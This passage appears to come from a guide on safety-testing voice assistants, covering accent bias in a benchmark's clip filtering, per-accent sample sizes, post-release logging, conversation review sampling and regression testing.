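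A benchmark can accidentally exclude the speakers most at risk. *VoxSafeBench* discarded any clip in which Whisper got more than 5% of the words wrong. This removed 9.2% of the clips in African English and 6.8% of those in Indian English, compared with 1.4 to 5.3% for the varieties of Chinese. The rule makes a bad answer easier to interpret, because the model probably understood the question, but it also removes recordings that an assistant is likely to mishear.

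Splitting a test by accent leaves fewer trials for each group. If a developer divides 520 requests equally among seven accents, each gets about 74, and even if the assistant handles all 74 safely, its true failure rate for that accent could still be as high as about 4%. It is better to record a full set of requests for each accent the product will serve. For toys, the set should include recordings of real children, made with their parents' consent, so that developers can replay the same questions after every change without asking a child to test an unsafe product.

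### What to log after release

After release, the assistant will meet requests that no test contained. When it gives a harmful answer, the developer needs to know which part failed, something outsiders could not determine for the plush rabbit. A useful record would contain:

- the versions of the model, recogniser, synthesiser and filter, and the instructions in use
- what the recogniser thought the user said, and how confident it was
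- the reply the model wrote, and the part of it the user heard before any interruption
- the filter's scores and what it blocked
- any web page the assistant read from and any device it operated
- the time at which each person or program started and stopped

If a speech-to-speech model has no recogniser, the developer has to transcribe the conversation afterwards, and the transcript may not match the words the model responded to. Reviewers could resolve many of these cases by listening to the original audio, but audio is the most sensitive part of the record, particularly in a home with children. A reasonable compromise is to keep audio only from users who have agreed, delete it after a short fixed period, and limit who can listen.

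Reviewers should look at two samples of conversations. The first contains conversations that a filter flagged or a user complained about, and reading these is the quickest way to find faults. The second is random, as in an audit of training conversations, and lets reviewers estimate how common harmful answers are. If they find none in 3,000 random answers, the rate is probably below 0.1%. That could still mean up to 1,000 harmful answers a day for a product that gives a million.

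Each confirmed failure should become a new test, together with a few harmless requests that resemble it. The developer can then rerun all the tests whenever any part of the assistant changes, including the voice. Some changes are outside the developer's control. For example, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o-Audio before Wang, Liu and colleagues had finished their follow-up experiments. A company that builds on another company's model should therefore log the version it receives and repeat its tests on a schedule, even if it has changed nothing itself.
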